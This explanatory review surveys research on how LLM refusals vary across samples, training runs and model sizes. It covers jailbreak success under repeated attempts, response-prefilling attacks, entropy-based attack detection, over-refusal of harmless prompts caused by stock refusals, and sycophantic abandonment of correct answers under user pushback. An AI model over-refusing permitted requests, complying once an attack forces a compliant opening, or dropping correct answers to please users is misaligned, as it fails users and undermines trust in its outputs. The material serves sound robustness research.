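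Some of the changes are less serious than a switch between refusing and complying. On average, 24.9 per cent of prompts had a change when Larsen used three labels (refusal, partial compliance and compliance), 17.8 per cent when partial compliance counted as compliance, and 11.4 per cent when it counted as refusal. In an analysis of Llama 3.1 8B, 89 per cent of requests for copyrighted text had a stability index below 0.8, compared with 22 per cent of requests about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. Models may vary most where their training left it unclear whether a request is harmful.

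The judge also caused some of the label changes. At temperature 0, Qwen2.5 7B gave exactly the same text for all five seeds on only 154 prompts (17.6 per cent), and the judge labelled the identical copies inconsistently on nine of those. Judge error therefore accounts for at least nine of the model's 81 label changes at this temperature. Low-level numerical differences probably caused many of the others, since the model's text usually varied between seeds.

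Larsen's advice on how many responses to sample is based on Llama 3.1 8B. A single response matched the majority label of all 20 responses on 92.5 per cent of prompts, three matched on 95.1 per cent and ten on 97.8 per cent. For agreement above 97 per cent at a fixed temperature, Larsen recommends one sample at temperature 0, three at 0.3, and five at 0.7 or above. The recommendation of five is weak because there were only five responses at each temperature, so a sample of five always matches the majority label.

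These numbers are also too low to show whether an attacker who keeps trying could succeed. If a model refuses a prompt 17 times and complies three times, three samples will usually give the majority label of refusal, but an attacker with ten attempts would succeed about 80 per cent of the time. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a behaviour at least once, a tester needs 29 samples if it occurs 10 per cent of the time and 299 if it occurs 1 per cent of the time.

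The four models resembled the consistent assistant more than the erratic one. They complied fully at least once in 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and prompt, or 13 per cent. In the median case among these, the model complied about half the time, so an attacker would need two attempts on average. Compliance was concentrated on a minority of prompts, though 20 samples would miss many prompts on which a model complies once in a hundred attempts.

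### Twin models

Larsen varied the sampling seed and kept the models the same. Chang and colleagues also varied the training runs, using a design borrowed from studies of human twins. They gave two copies of one pretrained model the same safety training, changing only the order of the examples. They call the resulting models identical twins because the two share everything from before safety training. They compared each twin with models from a separate pretraining run on the same data, and with models pretrained on other data. If the data determined which jailbreaks work, models from separate runs on the same data would be nearly as similar as twins.

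Failure rates on individual prompts had an average correlation of 0.984 between twins and 0.811 between separate runs on the same data. Changing the data as well lowered the correlation only a little, to 0.779. Even repeating a pretraining run with the same seed gave a correlation of 0.844, so failure rates on individual prompts depend on small numerical differences that accumulate during training.

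This limits what a test of one model can show about another trained in the same way. Of the prompts that got past a model at least nine times in ten, 75 per cent did so with the model's twin, and 61 per cent with a model from a separate run on the same data. The most effective of 91 jailbreak templates against one model was also the most effective against its twin in 67 per cent of cases, but against a model from a separate run in only 27 per cent. However, a prompt that almost always worked on one model almost never failed completely on the other.

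For one dataset, Chang and colleagues repeated the experiment at three sizes, with the same safety training.

| | 150M | 300M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average non-refusal rate | 78.4% | 70.3% | 49.1% |
| Prompts never refused | 15.4% | 13.4% | 8.5% |
| Prompts always refused | 0% | 0.7% | 11.6% |
| Variance between prompts | 0.042 | 0.069 | 0.122 |
| Correlation between twins | 0.988 | 0.981 | 0.985 |
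| Correlation between separate runs | 0.784 | 0.770 | 0.814 |

Larger models refused more often, but at every size the set of refused prompts varied between runs. The larger models were also pretrained for longer, so parameter count is not the only difference between the models.

The published figures also show how much each model varied when it received the same prompt again. If a prompt has a non-refusal rate of p, two responses to it will differ in whether they refuse with probability 2p(1 − p). Averaged over prompts, this is

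chance that two responses differ = 2 × (m(1 − m) − v)

where m is the average non-refusal rate and v is the variance between prompts. The result is about 25 per cent at 150 million parameters, 28 per cent at 300 million and 26 per cent at 1 billion. Larger models therefore refused much more often, but their decisions were about as likely to change when the same prompt was sent again.

The smallest model's decisions could vary less, however, because it refused so rarely. If its non-refusal rate had been the same on every prompt, two responses would have differed 34 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the largest. By that standard, chance accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in the smallest model's decisions and half of the variation in the largest's, and differences between prompts accounted for the rest. The largest model was therefore more consistent on a given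 prompt. Few results cover size, robustness and variation between samples together, as this one does, but all three models are tiny by current standards.

The absolute rates are also too high, because the judge missed many refusals. It put the average non-refusal rate at 52.8 per cent across the 1-billion-parameter models trained on all 25 datasets, but a check against human labels reduced this to 27.8 per cent. If the judge made more mistakes at some sizes than at others, the trend would also change. A response that does not refuse is not necessarily harmful, especially if it comes from a model with 150 million parameters.

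### Token entropy in refusals and attacked responses

Uncertainty can also be measured within a single response by token entropy, which is how spread out the model's probabilities are at each token. *Safety Instincts* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured the average token entropy of responses to 1,000 jailbreak attempts. Safe responses had lower entropy than harmful ones in all four models tested.

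| Model | Safe responses | Harmful responses | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.668 | 1.158 | 0.490 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 1.161 | 0.684 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.911 | 1.413 | 0.502 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.651 | 1.016 | 0.365 |

Safe responses had low entropy from the first few tokens onwards, while the entropy of harmful ones stayed higher and fluctuated more. Within responses, words that described the harm had the lowest entropy and words that signalled willingness to help had the highest. Shen and colleagues think this happens because safety training repeats a limited set of refusals so often that the model learns to predict them confidently, whereas a jailbreak makes it generate text that it has rarely produced.

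In both families, the larger model's refusals had lower entropy than the smaller one's. This fits the decline in diversity with size on ordinary prompts, but the comparison covers only two pairs of models, and the Llama models come from different releases. The difference between safe and harmful responses grew with size in Llama and shrank in Qwen2.5.

Shen and colleagues interpret the difference as a sign that models know when they should refuse. A simpler explanation is that refusals are stock phrases, which are easy to predict. They used the difference in training by rewarding models for low-entropy responses to 15,000 prompts, without labelling any response as safe or harmful. The share of jailbreaks that Llama 3.1 8B resisted, averaged over 20 attack methods, rose from 84.3 to 99.1 per cent, and its scores on general benchmarks hardly changed. But the reward favours any confident response,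 so it could make a model less robust if the model complies with harmful requests confidently.

*Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy* (Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues, 2026) uses a related signal to detect attacks. It measures how improbable the first ten tokens of a response are, giving more weight to tokens that contribute more to its meaning. This needs only one response, unlike semantic entropy. The paper tests eight models on 50 harmless prompts, 50 plain harmful ones and 50 jailbreaks. The table gives the typical score for each kind of prompt in six of the models. The figures in brackets are the share of harmful prompts that the model answered.

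| Model | Harmless | Plain harmful | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.15 | 0.12 (0%) | 0.44 (100%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.23 (6%) | 1.22 (100%) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.12 | 0.14 (62%) | 0.59 (100%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 8B | 0.12 | 0.16 (94%) | 0.81 (100%) |
| Falcon3 7B | 0.21 | 0.02 (0%) | 0.09 (0%) |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.19 | 0.23 (86%) | 0.16 (96%) |

Jailbreaks raised the score several-fold in the first four models. The score stayed low in Falcon3, where every jailbreak failed, and in Vicuna, which had little safety training and answered most harmful requests even without a jailbreak. Both exceptions fit the idea that the score rises when an attack overcomes trained refusals.

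But the distilled DeepSeek model answered nearly all the plain harmful requests, and its score on them was close to its score on harmless ones. Compliance with harmful requests is therefore not always uncertain, at least in the first ten tokens. The jailbreaks also contained unusual instructions about style and persona, which could make the opening of any response less predictable. Testing harmless questions with the same instructions would show how much of the increase comes from the instructions alone.

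The score detected 98 per cent of successful jailbreaks on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 40 per cent for Llama Guard 3 1B, a small safety classifier that was also given only ten tokens. But it raises many false alarms, because Rubenbauer and colleagues set the threshold at the score that a quarter of harmless prompts exceed. If one prompt in a hundred were a jailbreak and the rest were harmless, only about 4 per cent of the alarms would be real. The method might still be useful for choosing which responses to check more carefully. Rubenbauer and colleagues did not test attackers who try to keep the score low.

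### Do small models become less stable under pressure?

Brom, Di Oliveira and Weigang (2026) claim in *Trait and Consistency Evaluation* that smaller models can gain accuracy under adversarial prompts while their behaviour becomes less stable. They call this the Adversarial Compensation Effect. They used their framework, TraCE-LLM, to test five models on 135 multiple-choice questions, each in three forms: the plain question, the question with a request to reason step by step, and an adversarial version. Each model answered each version five times, for a total of 10,125 responses.

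The adversarial prompts warned that the model's reasoning might be flawed and that the question might be misleading, and they let the model reject all four options and write its own answer. They did not argue for a wrong answer. They also contained no harmful requests, so they were a form of pressure rather than a jailbreak, and the results don't measure refusals. The option to write a new answer could lower accuracy by itself, since every question had a correct answer among the original four. The adversarial prompts also asked for step-by-step reasoning, so the step-by-step prompt is a fairer comparison than the plain one.

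The accuracy results do not support the claim. The table shows each model's weighted F1, a score based on how many answers were right, together with the paper's instability index.

| Model | Plain | Step by step | Adversarial | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.702 | 0.758 | 0.783 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.860 | 0.852 | 0.812 | 0.54 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.837 | 0.859 | 0.840 | 0.27 |
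| Grok-3-mini | 0.910 | 0.914 | 0.889 | 1.09 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 0.892 | 0.888 | 0.823 | 0.39 |

Only GPT-4o-mini scored higher on the adversarial prompt than on both of the other prompts. GPT-4.1-nano, which Brom and colleagues present as a main example of a fragile small model, scored almost five points lower on it than on the plain prompt. They illustrate the effect with three questions on which a model's answer changed from wrong to right, but such cases are easy to find even when overall accuracy falls.

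The evidence of instability is also weak. The index measures how far a model's average profile moves between the three kinds of prompt, not how much its answers vary when the same prompt is repeated. Brom and colleagues also report that the originality of GPT-4.1-nano's answers became much more variable under the adversarial prompt, but the table they cite compares correct answers with incorrect ones. Language models scored the answers for originality and depth of reasoning. On 135 responses that people also rated, the correlation between the model and human scores was close to zero for both traits.

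The five models could not show the effect of size even with better measurements, because they come from four developers and only DeepSeek-chat has a published parameter count (671 billion in total, about 37 billion active). DeepSeek-chat lost the most accuracy under the adversarial prompt. The two OpenAI models are both small tiers, but they belong to different generations, and their accuracy changed in opposite directions. A useful test would repeat the same prompts across one open model family and measure how often each model changes its answer.

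## Fixed refusals produced by safety training

Safety training can make a model give the same refusal to almost every harmful request. In *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026) tested a version of Qwen2.5-14B that earlier researchers had adversarially trained. They sampled 1,000 responses to each of 100 harmful requests. The 100,000 responses contained only 268 different texts, and 99.66 per cent of the responses were identical. The model also flatly refused 112 of 250 safe prompts, always with the sentence "Sorry, I can't do that."

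The same model gave 99,699 different responses before adversarial training. Two long responses that differ by one word count as different, so this number is a weak measure of how varied their content was. The figure of 268 is easier to interpret, because identical texts have identical content.

### Learning a sentence or learning to refuse

The earlier researchers used a method called distributional adversarial training (DAT), which pairs a wide range of attacked prompts with a prescribed refusal. For each pair, training reduces

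loss = −Σ ln P(next token of the refusal | attacked prompt, refusal so far)

It also lowers the probability of a sample harmful response.

The loss falls as that exact refusal becomes more likely. Because probabilities add up to one, other responses, which can include other refusals, must become less likely overall. Suppose the bookseller's assistant responds to a disguised request with a spoiler 60 per cent of the time and with each of ten different refusals 4 per cent of the time. Training on one of those refusals might raise its probability to 99 per cent, leaving 1 per cent for the spoiler and the other nine refusals together. A model that had learned to refuse in general might instead give each of the ten refusals 9.9 per cent of the time. Both models refuse at least 99 per cent of the time, so comparing their refusal rates would not show how they differ.

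To test whether models had learned to refuse or had only learned one sentence, Akhondzadeh and colleagues took 26 plain harmful requests and calculated the probability each model assigned to a fixed set of refusals and harmful answers. All kinds of refusal should become more likely if a model has learned to refuse, but only its own usual refusal should if it has learned one sentence. The table shows the average change in log-probability per token from the original model, in nats, over at most the first 16 tokens. "ASD" is adversarial self-distillation, the alternative training method that the paper proposes.

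| Model | Its own usual refusals | Other models' refusals | Generic refusals | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, DAT | +4.03 | −32.8 | −45.5 | −105.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ASD | +1.04 | +1.59 | +0.75 | −0.83 |
| Llama 3 8B, DAT | +2.78 | −6.18 | −9.60 | −23.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, ASD | +0.19 | +0.26 | +0.23 | −0.26 |

With DAT, each token of Qwen's own refusal became about 56 times as likely, while other models' refusals became less likely by a factor of more than 10¹⁴ per token. With ASD, all three kinds of refusal became more likely. But DAT also reduced the likelihood of harmful answers far more than ASD did, so concentrating probability on one sentence did not leave the usual harmful answers easy to elicit.

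These figures come from one training run per model, and the first column is based on only one or two sentences for each. A more closely matched comparison on Llama 3 8B gave results in the same direction. After one round of fine-tuning on the original model's answers to unaltered requests, the model's own usual refusals became more likely (+0.63) and generic ones less likely (−0.48). One round of ASD with the same attacks did not change the likelihood of the model's usual refusals and made generic ones slightly more likely (+0.08). However, that round of ASD barely improved the model's robustness, so there was less change to detect.

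### Recovery probability

A model that nearly always opens with a refusal may still behave badly if its response starts some other way. Akhondzadeh and colleagues define the recovery probability, r(w), as the chance that a model goes on to refuse after a response has begun with the words w. It depends on the next token and everything that could follow:

r(w) = Σ P(v | w) × r(w followed by v)

where the sum is over every possible next token v.

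Suppose two versions of the bookseller's assistant each have a 0.1 per cent chance of beginning a response with "The murderer is", and otherwise refuse. After those words, the first version always declines to name anyone, while the second always gives the name. Their overall refusal rates are 100 and 99.9 per cent, so a test with 100 samples would miss the difference about 90 per cent of the time. But an attacker who can force the response to begin with those words will always get the name from the second version and never from the first.

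Training on a fixed refusal does not determine which version results. Its loss depends only on the next-word probabilities after "Sorry", "Sorry, I" and so on, not on those after "The murderer is", so the two versions can have exactly the same loss. DAT's penalty on a sample harmful response does not determine the version either. It discourages one next word at each point in that response, and a model can avoid that word by refusing or by giving the ending in different words.

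The proof assumes that a model's probabilities after one opening can change independently of those after another. In a real network the same parameters produce all of them, so training on one refusal also affects the probabilities after other openings. The proof shows only that the loss does not guarantee recovery, and real models may still recover.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues made the trained models continue from the first few tokens of harmful answers given by the original models. With no forced tokens, both trained Qwen models almost always refused. After eight forced tokens, the DAT version no longer refused directly, while the ASD version still did in a substantial share of cases. But the DAT version rarely gave harmful content and mostly stopped at once or repeated itself.

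The result for Llama 3 8B was different. After eight forced tokens, the DAT version refused 16 per cent of the time and the ASD version 6 per cent, and both complied 9 per cent of the time. After sixteen, the ASD version complied 13 per cent of the time and the DAT version 11 per cent. The evidence that ASD teaches a model to recover therefore comes only from Qwen.

### Training on the model's own responses

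ASD trains the model to respond to an attack prompt as it would to the original request, instead of giving a prescribed refusal. Each round begins with about 228,000 attempts to break the current model, using several kinds of attack. The model then responds to the prompts from the successful attempts. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, receives the original request and the model's response so far, and supplies probabilities for the next token. Training moves the model's probabilities towards the teacher's at every token of each response that a judge considers harmful.

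The training responses come from the model under attack, so they include harmful openings that a fixed refusal never contains. If an attacked assistant writes "The murderer is", the teacher can still steer the next words towards a refusal. For Llama, the teacher also receives a statement that the request is harmful and an instruction to refuse it.

The measure of difference is the KL divergence, this time from the model to the teacher, which penalises the model heavily for continuations that it considers likely and the teacher considers unlikely. If K is the divergence between their complete continuations after the words w, then

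|r(w) of the model − r(w) of the teacher| ≤ √(K/2)

When K is 0.02, the two recovery probabilities differ by at most 10 percentage points. When K is 2 or more, the limit is 100 points or more, so the bound guarantees nothing. The bound is also useful only if the teacher recovers. In practice, training uses shortcuts, such as averaging over tokens and skipping responses judged harmless, so a low training loss does not prove that K is small.

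The next table compares the trained models. Akhondzadeh and colleagues tested them with five kinds of attack on 100 requests not used in training, and counted a request as broken if any attempt succeeded. The last column shows how many of the 250 safe prompts each model answered.

| Model | Requests broken | Different responses in 100,000 | Most common response | Safe prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
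| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 100% | 99,699 | 0.03% | 84.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DAT | 44% | 268 | 99.66% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ASD | 14% | 99,981 | 0.01% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DAT then ASD | 1% | 77 | 99.89% | 35.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 100% | 67,289 | 2.37% | 80.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, DAT | 47% | 161 | 99.74% | 42.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, ASD | 8% | 72,999 | 4.75% | 44.0% |

ASD made both models much harder to break than DAT did, though the size of its lead is uncertain. One attack, in which another language model rewrites the request, succeeded on 35 per cent of requests to the Qwen DAT model. DAT's developers had reported zero for that attack and 18 per cent for all attacks together, which is close to ASD's 14 per cent. The Llama figure may also overstate ASD's lead, because the researchers chose the training round that scored best on the same 100 requests. After two later rounds, attacks succeeded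 on 14 and 16 per cent of the requests.

The main drawback is over-refusal. The Qwen model answered 84 per cent of safe prompts before ASD and 31 per cent afterwards. It refused 64 per cent of prompts that used violent words figuratively, up from 4 per cent, and 68 per cent of those that used a word with a second, harmless meaning, up from 8 per cent. In one response, it called ending a Python process inappropriate before giving the commands to do it. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, barely changed, so that test would not have revealed the problem.

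A second part of the training limits over-refusal by keeping the model close to its earlier behaviour on ordinary prompts. In a one-round test on Llama, the model answered 76 per cent of the 250 safe prompts with this part and none without it. Some of ASD's robustness on Qwen may therefore come from refusing more prompts of every kind.

The two base models have 14 billion and 8 billion parameters but belong to different families, so their results cannot show how model size affects fixed refusals.

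### Is a uniform refusal a weakness?

A uniform refusal has practical advantages. A company can find nearly every refusal in its logs by searching for one sentence, and needs to check that sentence only once for tone and accuracy. A fixed sentence also can't leak information, whereas an assistant that explains why it won't discuss something may reveal what it was meant to withhold.

An attacker also gains little by repeating a request to a model whose refusals are uniform. Akhondzadeh and colleagues sent each of 100 plain harmful requests 1,000 times. The Llama DAT model never complied, while the more varied ASD version complied at least once with five of the requests. On Qwen, each version complied with one. The most uniform model in the table, which was trained with DAT and then ASD, was also the hardest to break.

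However, a uniform refusal makes shallow learning harder to notice. The two bookseller's assistants that behave differently only once a response has begun with "The murderer is" would give the same refusal in almost every ordinary test, and reading thousands of these refusals would not show which assistant goes back to refusing after those words. An audit would need to start some responses with a compliant opening and check what follows. A flat refusal also doesn't help a customer whose request was harmless. The ASD version of Qwen refused more of the safe prompts, but nearly always indirectly, and some of its responses still contained useful information.

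Uniform refusals therefore justify further testing but do not prove that a model is fragile. In the Llama results, the model with the fixed refusal recovered more often than the one with varied refusals.

### Refusal wording in the training data

Stock refusals can also cause over-refusal, and rewording them solves only part of the problem. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) divided safety-training responses into a refusal statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and a rationale explaining what is wrong with the request. They fine-tuned base models on 256 safety examples and 1,024 ordinary ones, changing only the form of the safety responses.

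Llama 3.1 8B trained on both parts refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. When trained on rationales alone, it gave the balloon instructions but still responded with a warning when asked about blowing up a house. The next table shows the share of harmless but risky-sounding prompts that each model answered.

| Model | Stock refusal and rationale | 15 refusal wordings and rationale | Rationale only |
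|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 55% | 65% |
| Mistral 7B | 52% | 63% | 76% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 48% | 48% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47% | 55% | 71% |

Using fifteen refusal wordings reduced over-refusal in three of the four models and made no difference to Gemma. It also made Mistral less safe, raising its compliance with plainly harmful requests from 1 to 10 per cent on one benchmark and from 0 to 9 per cent on another. Training on rationales alone did better on harmless prompts in every model. With this training, Mistral complied with 4 and 6 per cent of the harmful requests on the two benchmarks, more than with stock refusals but less than with fifteen wordings.

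On four benchmarks that included jailbreaks, models trained only on rationales were about as robust as those trained on both rationales and refusal statements. Their average rates of harmful compliance differed by at most one percentage point.

A fixed opening can cause over-refusal even if it contains no refusal. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every rationale, the share of harmless prompts answered fell from 65 to 45 per cent for Llama and by 6 to 24 points for the other three models. When a user asked how to fix a cracked pipe, one model trained this way thanked them and recommended a plumber, while the version trained without the opening explained how to make the repair. The models had probably learned to link the opening with risky-sounding words, and then to follow it with a warning.

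In another test, Kim and Kim added the refusal statement only to training responses about one risky word. When that word was "shoot", Llama's compliance with harmless prompts containing it fell from 88 to 72 per cent. Compliance stayed the same or fell by 2 percentage points for prompts about drugs, killing and stealing, but fell from 60 to 42 per cent for prompts about money.

Stock refusals also made the first token of a response to a harmful prompt much more predictable. Its average entropy was between 0.01 and 0.04 nats in the four models trained on refusal statements with rationales, and between 0.62 and 1.11 nats in those trained on rationales alone. On ordinary prompts, the difference was at most 0.14 nats, so variety was lost mainly on harmful prompts.

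The effect on over-refusal appeared at every size Kim and Kim tested, from 2 to 72 billion parameters. They trained all the models on the same data with the same settings, so the sizes can be compared more cleanly than in most studies. The figures are again the share of harmless prompts that each model answered.

| Family | Sizes | Stock refusal and rationale | Rationale only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 3B, 7B, 72B | 48%, 47%, 49% | 69%, 71%, 76% |
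| Llama 3.1 | 8B, 70B | 40%, 52% | 65%, 71% |
| Gemma 2 | 2B, 9B | 49%, 48% | 69%, 68% |

After training on data that included stock refusals, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model refused harmless prompts almost exactly as often as the 3-billion-parameter one. The larger Llama model, trained the same way, answered more harmless prompts than the smaller one, but fewer than the smaller one answered after training on rationales alone. These results do not show how varied the refusals were, because each model gave only its most likely response.

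### What the first token reveals

The start of a response often shows whether it is a refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) examined answers to open-ended questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. Most refusals began with "I" in Llama 3.1 8B, and with "I" or "As" in Qwen3 8B. Almost no compliant answers began that way. In Llama, responses that were not refusals most often began with "The" or "To".

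In *Do Stop Me Now*, Kainan and Zychlinski (2025) classified conversations using the probabilities a model gives to every possible first token of its response before choosing one. They collected about 3,000 conversations that ended in a harmful request, a thank-you, a greeting or an ordinary message. A simple classifier assigned each conversation the most common type among the three conversations with the most similar first-token probabilities.

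| Type of model | Models | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Gemma 3 1B, Qwen2.5 1.5B, Llama 3.2 3B | 99.4% to 99.7% |
| Reasoning | DeepSeek-R1 8B, Phi-4 Reasoning Plus | 99.8% |
| Large | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 97.4%, 97.9% |

For the reasoning models, the researchers inserted an empty reasoning section so that the next token would be the first of the answer. The large models' slightly lower accuracy may result from their providers revealing only the 20 most likely tokens, rather than from their size.

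Kainan and Zychlinski took the labels from the prompts and did not check whether each model actually refused. The classifier may therefore have recognised harmful requests as well as upcoming refusals. Some of its apparent mistakes suggest that it did detect the kind of response the model was about to give. A model also has to decline ordinary requests with missing material, such as "Translate the sentence below into Japanese" with no sentence, and these requests had first-token probabilities similar to those of harmful ones.

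An early signal is useful to a company that wants to stop a stock response before paying for the rest. It also fits the idea that safety training can mainly affect the first few words. But it does not measure recovery, since a model may begin to comply and then refuse, even if its first token is highly predictable.

Sampling can make stock refusal openings less common. On harmful prompts that Qwen2.5-7B refused under greedy decoding, *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) found that the share of responses with such an opening fell from 72.5 to 61.7 and then 47.3 per cent as temperature increased. Many of the other responses still refused, in less conventional words.

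### Refusal wording across model sizes

No known study measures how refusal diversity changes across a full range of sizes in one model family. The closest evidence is *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and classified how they refused. The models included two sizes from each of two families. Each model answered each prompt only once, so the study shows how refusals vary between requests but not when the same request is repeated.

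The share of refusals that gave no reason fell in Llama 3.1 from 77 per cent at 8 billion parameters to 68 per cent at 70 billion, but rose in Qwen3 from 7 per cent at 8 billion to 18 per cent at 32 billion. Between the same two Qwen3 sizes, the share of refusals with an apology rose from 14 to 61 per cent. These differences show no general effect of size. In the two pairs discussed earlier, the larger models' refusals had lower token entropy, but this is only weak evidence that they are more uniform.

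Release date seems to matter more. GPT-4o, one of the older models in the study, gave no reason in 92 per cent of its refusals, and 72 per cent of those bare refusals were identical. Newer models usually explained what was wrong with the request and often suggested an alternative. Li and colleagues report that these models' refusals varied more in meaning, although a model could still give nearly the same explanation each time it received the same request.

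### From refusals to safe completions

OpenAI changed its safety training in 2025 to reward useful responses that stay within safety limits. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) argues that the older approach depended too much on how a request sounded. For example, OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a technical question about igniting fireworks but flatly refused a reworded version that asked for the same information.

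The new method, safe completion, first trains the model on examples of three kinds of response: a full answer, a partial answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal with a reason and alternatives. Reinforcement learning then scores each response by

reward = helpfulness × safety

where both scores range from 0 to 1. A dangerous answer with a safety score of 0 earns nothing, however helpful it is. Suppose a flat refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and a refusal that suggests a safe alternative scores 0.6. If both are completely safe, their rewards are 0.1 and 0.6. A reward that checked only whether the model had refused would score them equally, and so would give training no reason to favour the more useful one.

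Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training by comparing two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users and sampled four responses to each. The safe-completion version was safer than the other on prompts with unclear intent and about as safe on clearly harmless or malicious ones. It did slightly worse on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing, though its unsafe responses were generally less severe.

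Among safe responses to malicious prompts, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4. Part of that gain follows from the scale, which by definition gives a flat refusal the lowest score. Human ratings are better evidence. On 2,000 prompts about illegal activity, reviewers rated 90 per cent of the new version's responses safe, compared with 87 per cent for the refusal-trained version. They found the new version more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and the refusal-trained version more helpful in 30 per cent, and the rest were ties.

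OpenAI's released models showed a similar pattern. Reviewers rated 90 per cent of GPT-5 Thinking's responses safe and 85 per cent of o3's, but the two models also differ in capability, architecture and other training. Neither comparison measured response diversity, and OpenAI has not published the models' sizes. Safe completion encourages a model to fit its refusal to the request, so a request for a spoiler and a request for malware should no longer get the same refusal. The model could still give nearly the same refusal whenever someone repeats one of those requests.

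## Answers abandoned under user pushback, by model size

When a user disputes a correct answer, a model may abandon it even if the user gives no reason. This capitulation is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. Larger post-trained open models usually resist wrong suggestions better than very small ones. Among current commercial models, capitulation depends more on how hard the user's claim is to check than on which model is used. The studies behind these findings measure robustness, and some compare model sizes, but they do not measure response diversity.

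### Early findings on stated opinions

The first results suggested that larger models were more sycophantic. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Perez and colleagues used language models to write behavioural tests in 2022 and found that larger models more often repeated a user's preferred answer. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) found the same in Google's PaLM models, where agreement with the user rose by 19.8 per cent from 8 to 62 billion parameters and by another 10.0 per cent from 62 to 540 billion. But these tests did not measure whether models abandon correct answers under pushback, because they asked for views on subjects such as politics and philosophy, and the user stated an opinion before the model answered.

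Later results on factual questions are more mixed. When *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024) challenged models' answers, sycophancy did not fall with size in Llama 2 and rose with size in Qwen. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* found that larger models held their positions for more turns.

Part of the explanation may be that size helps mainly after post-training, as it does with jailbreaks. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 56 open models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters on factual questions with two options, adding text that endorsed the wrong one. They measured how strongly each model preferred the truth:

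truth margin = ln P(true answer) − ln P(false answer)

A model changes its answer when pressure reduces this margin by more than its starting value. If a model gives Canberra 90 per cent and Sydney 10 per cent, its margin is 2.2, and pressure that reduces it by 2.5 makes the model switch to Sydney. A model that starts at 99 to 1 has a margin of 4.6 and keeps its answer under the same pressure.

Larger instruction-tuned models had wider margins and were less sensitive to pressure, so they flipped their answers less often. Base models' margins also grew with size, but their flip rates barely changed. Instruction tuning made the model less robust in six of 23 matched pairs, and in five of those six, the models had 4 billion parameters or fewer.

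*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) also found that larger models adopted wrong opinions less often, although the trend levelled off above about 10 billion parameters. Both studies put the wrong suggestion in the same prompt as the question, so their results may not predict what happens when a user objects to an answer. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found that every base model tested deferred to claims in the prompt. Capitulation after an objection was largely absent from base models but present in every post-trained model.

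### Eight models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters

Aamir and Bin Adil tested how five Qwen2.5 models and three Llama models respond to pushback, using a pool of 568 trivia questions. After each answer, the user expressed simple doubt, cited an expert or other source, expressed distress or disappointment, or appealed to what other people thought. Each kind of pushback had five wordings, and every model saw the same wording for a given question. The models used greedy decoding, and a language model judged their answers.

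| Model | Correct answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 17.9% | 3.6% | 5.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 31.0% | 7.9% | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 23.7% | 13.3% | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.3% | 19.4% | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 15.1% | 22.9% | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 34.6% | 9.7% | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.2% | 17.8% | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.9% | 33.3% | 1.0 |

Before collecting any data, Aamir and Bin Adil predicted that models of every size would abandon correct answers at a higher rate than they corrected wrong ones. But the two rates were about equal by 7 to 8 billion parameters, mostly because larger models corrected more of their wrong answers. Qwen2.5's 0.5- and 7-billion-parameter models abandoned correct answers at almost the same rate, but the larger one corrected wrong answers more than five times as often.

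The correction rates are less reliable than the rest of the table. They come from only 120 to 224 responses per model, and the main test included only questions for which the model's first answer had passed a text-matching check. The "wrong" first answers therefore seem to be ones that passed this check but that the judge marked wrong. In a comparison with 200 human labels, the judge's most common error was marking a correct answer as wrong, so in some apparent corrections the first answer may already have been right.

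### Firmness and correctness

Equal rates do not make pushback harmless, because a model that is usually right has more correct answers to lose. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, expresses the overall effect as

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × k

where a is the accuracy of the first answers, c is the share of wrong answers corrected and k is the share of correct answers lost. Pushback raises accuracy only if a is below c ÷ (c + k). For Qwen2.5-7B, the rates in the table put this break-even point at about 51 per cent. The model answered about 61 per cent of the 568 questions correctly, so pushback would cost it about 3.5 points of accuracy if those rates applied to the whole pool.

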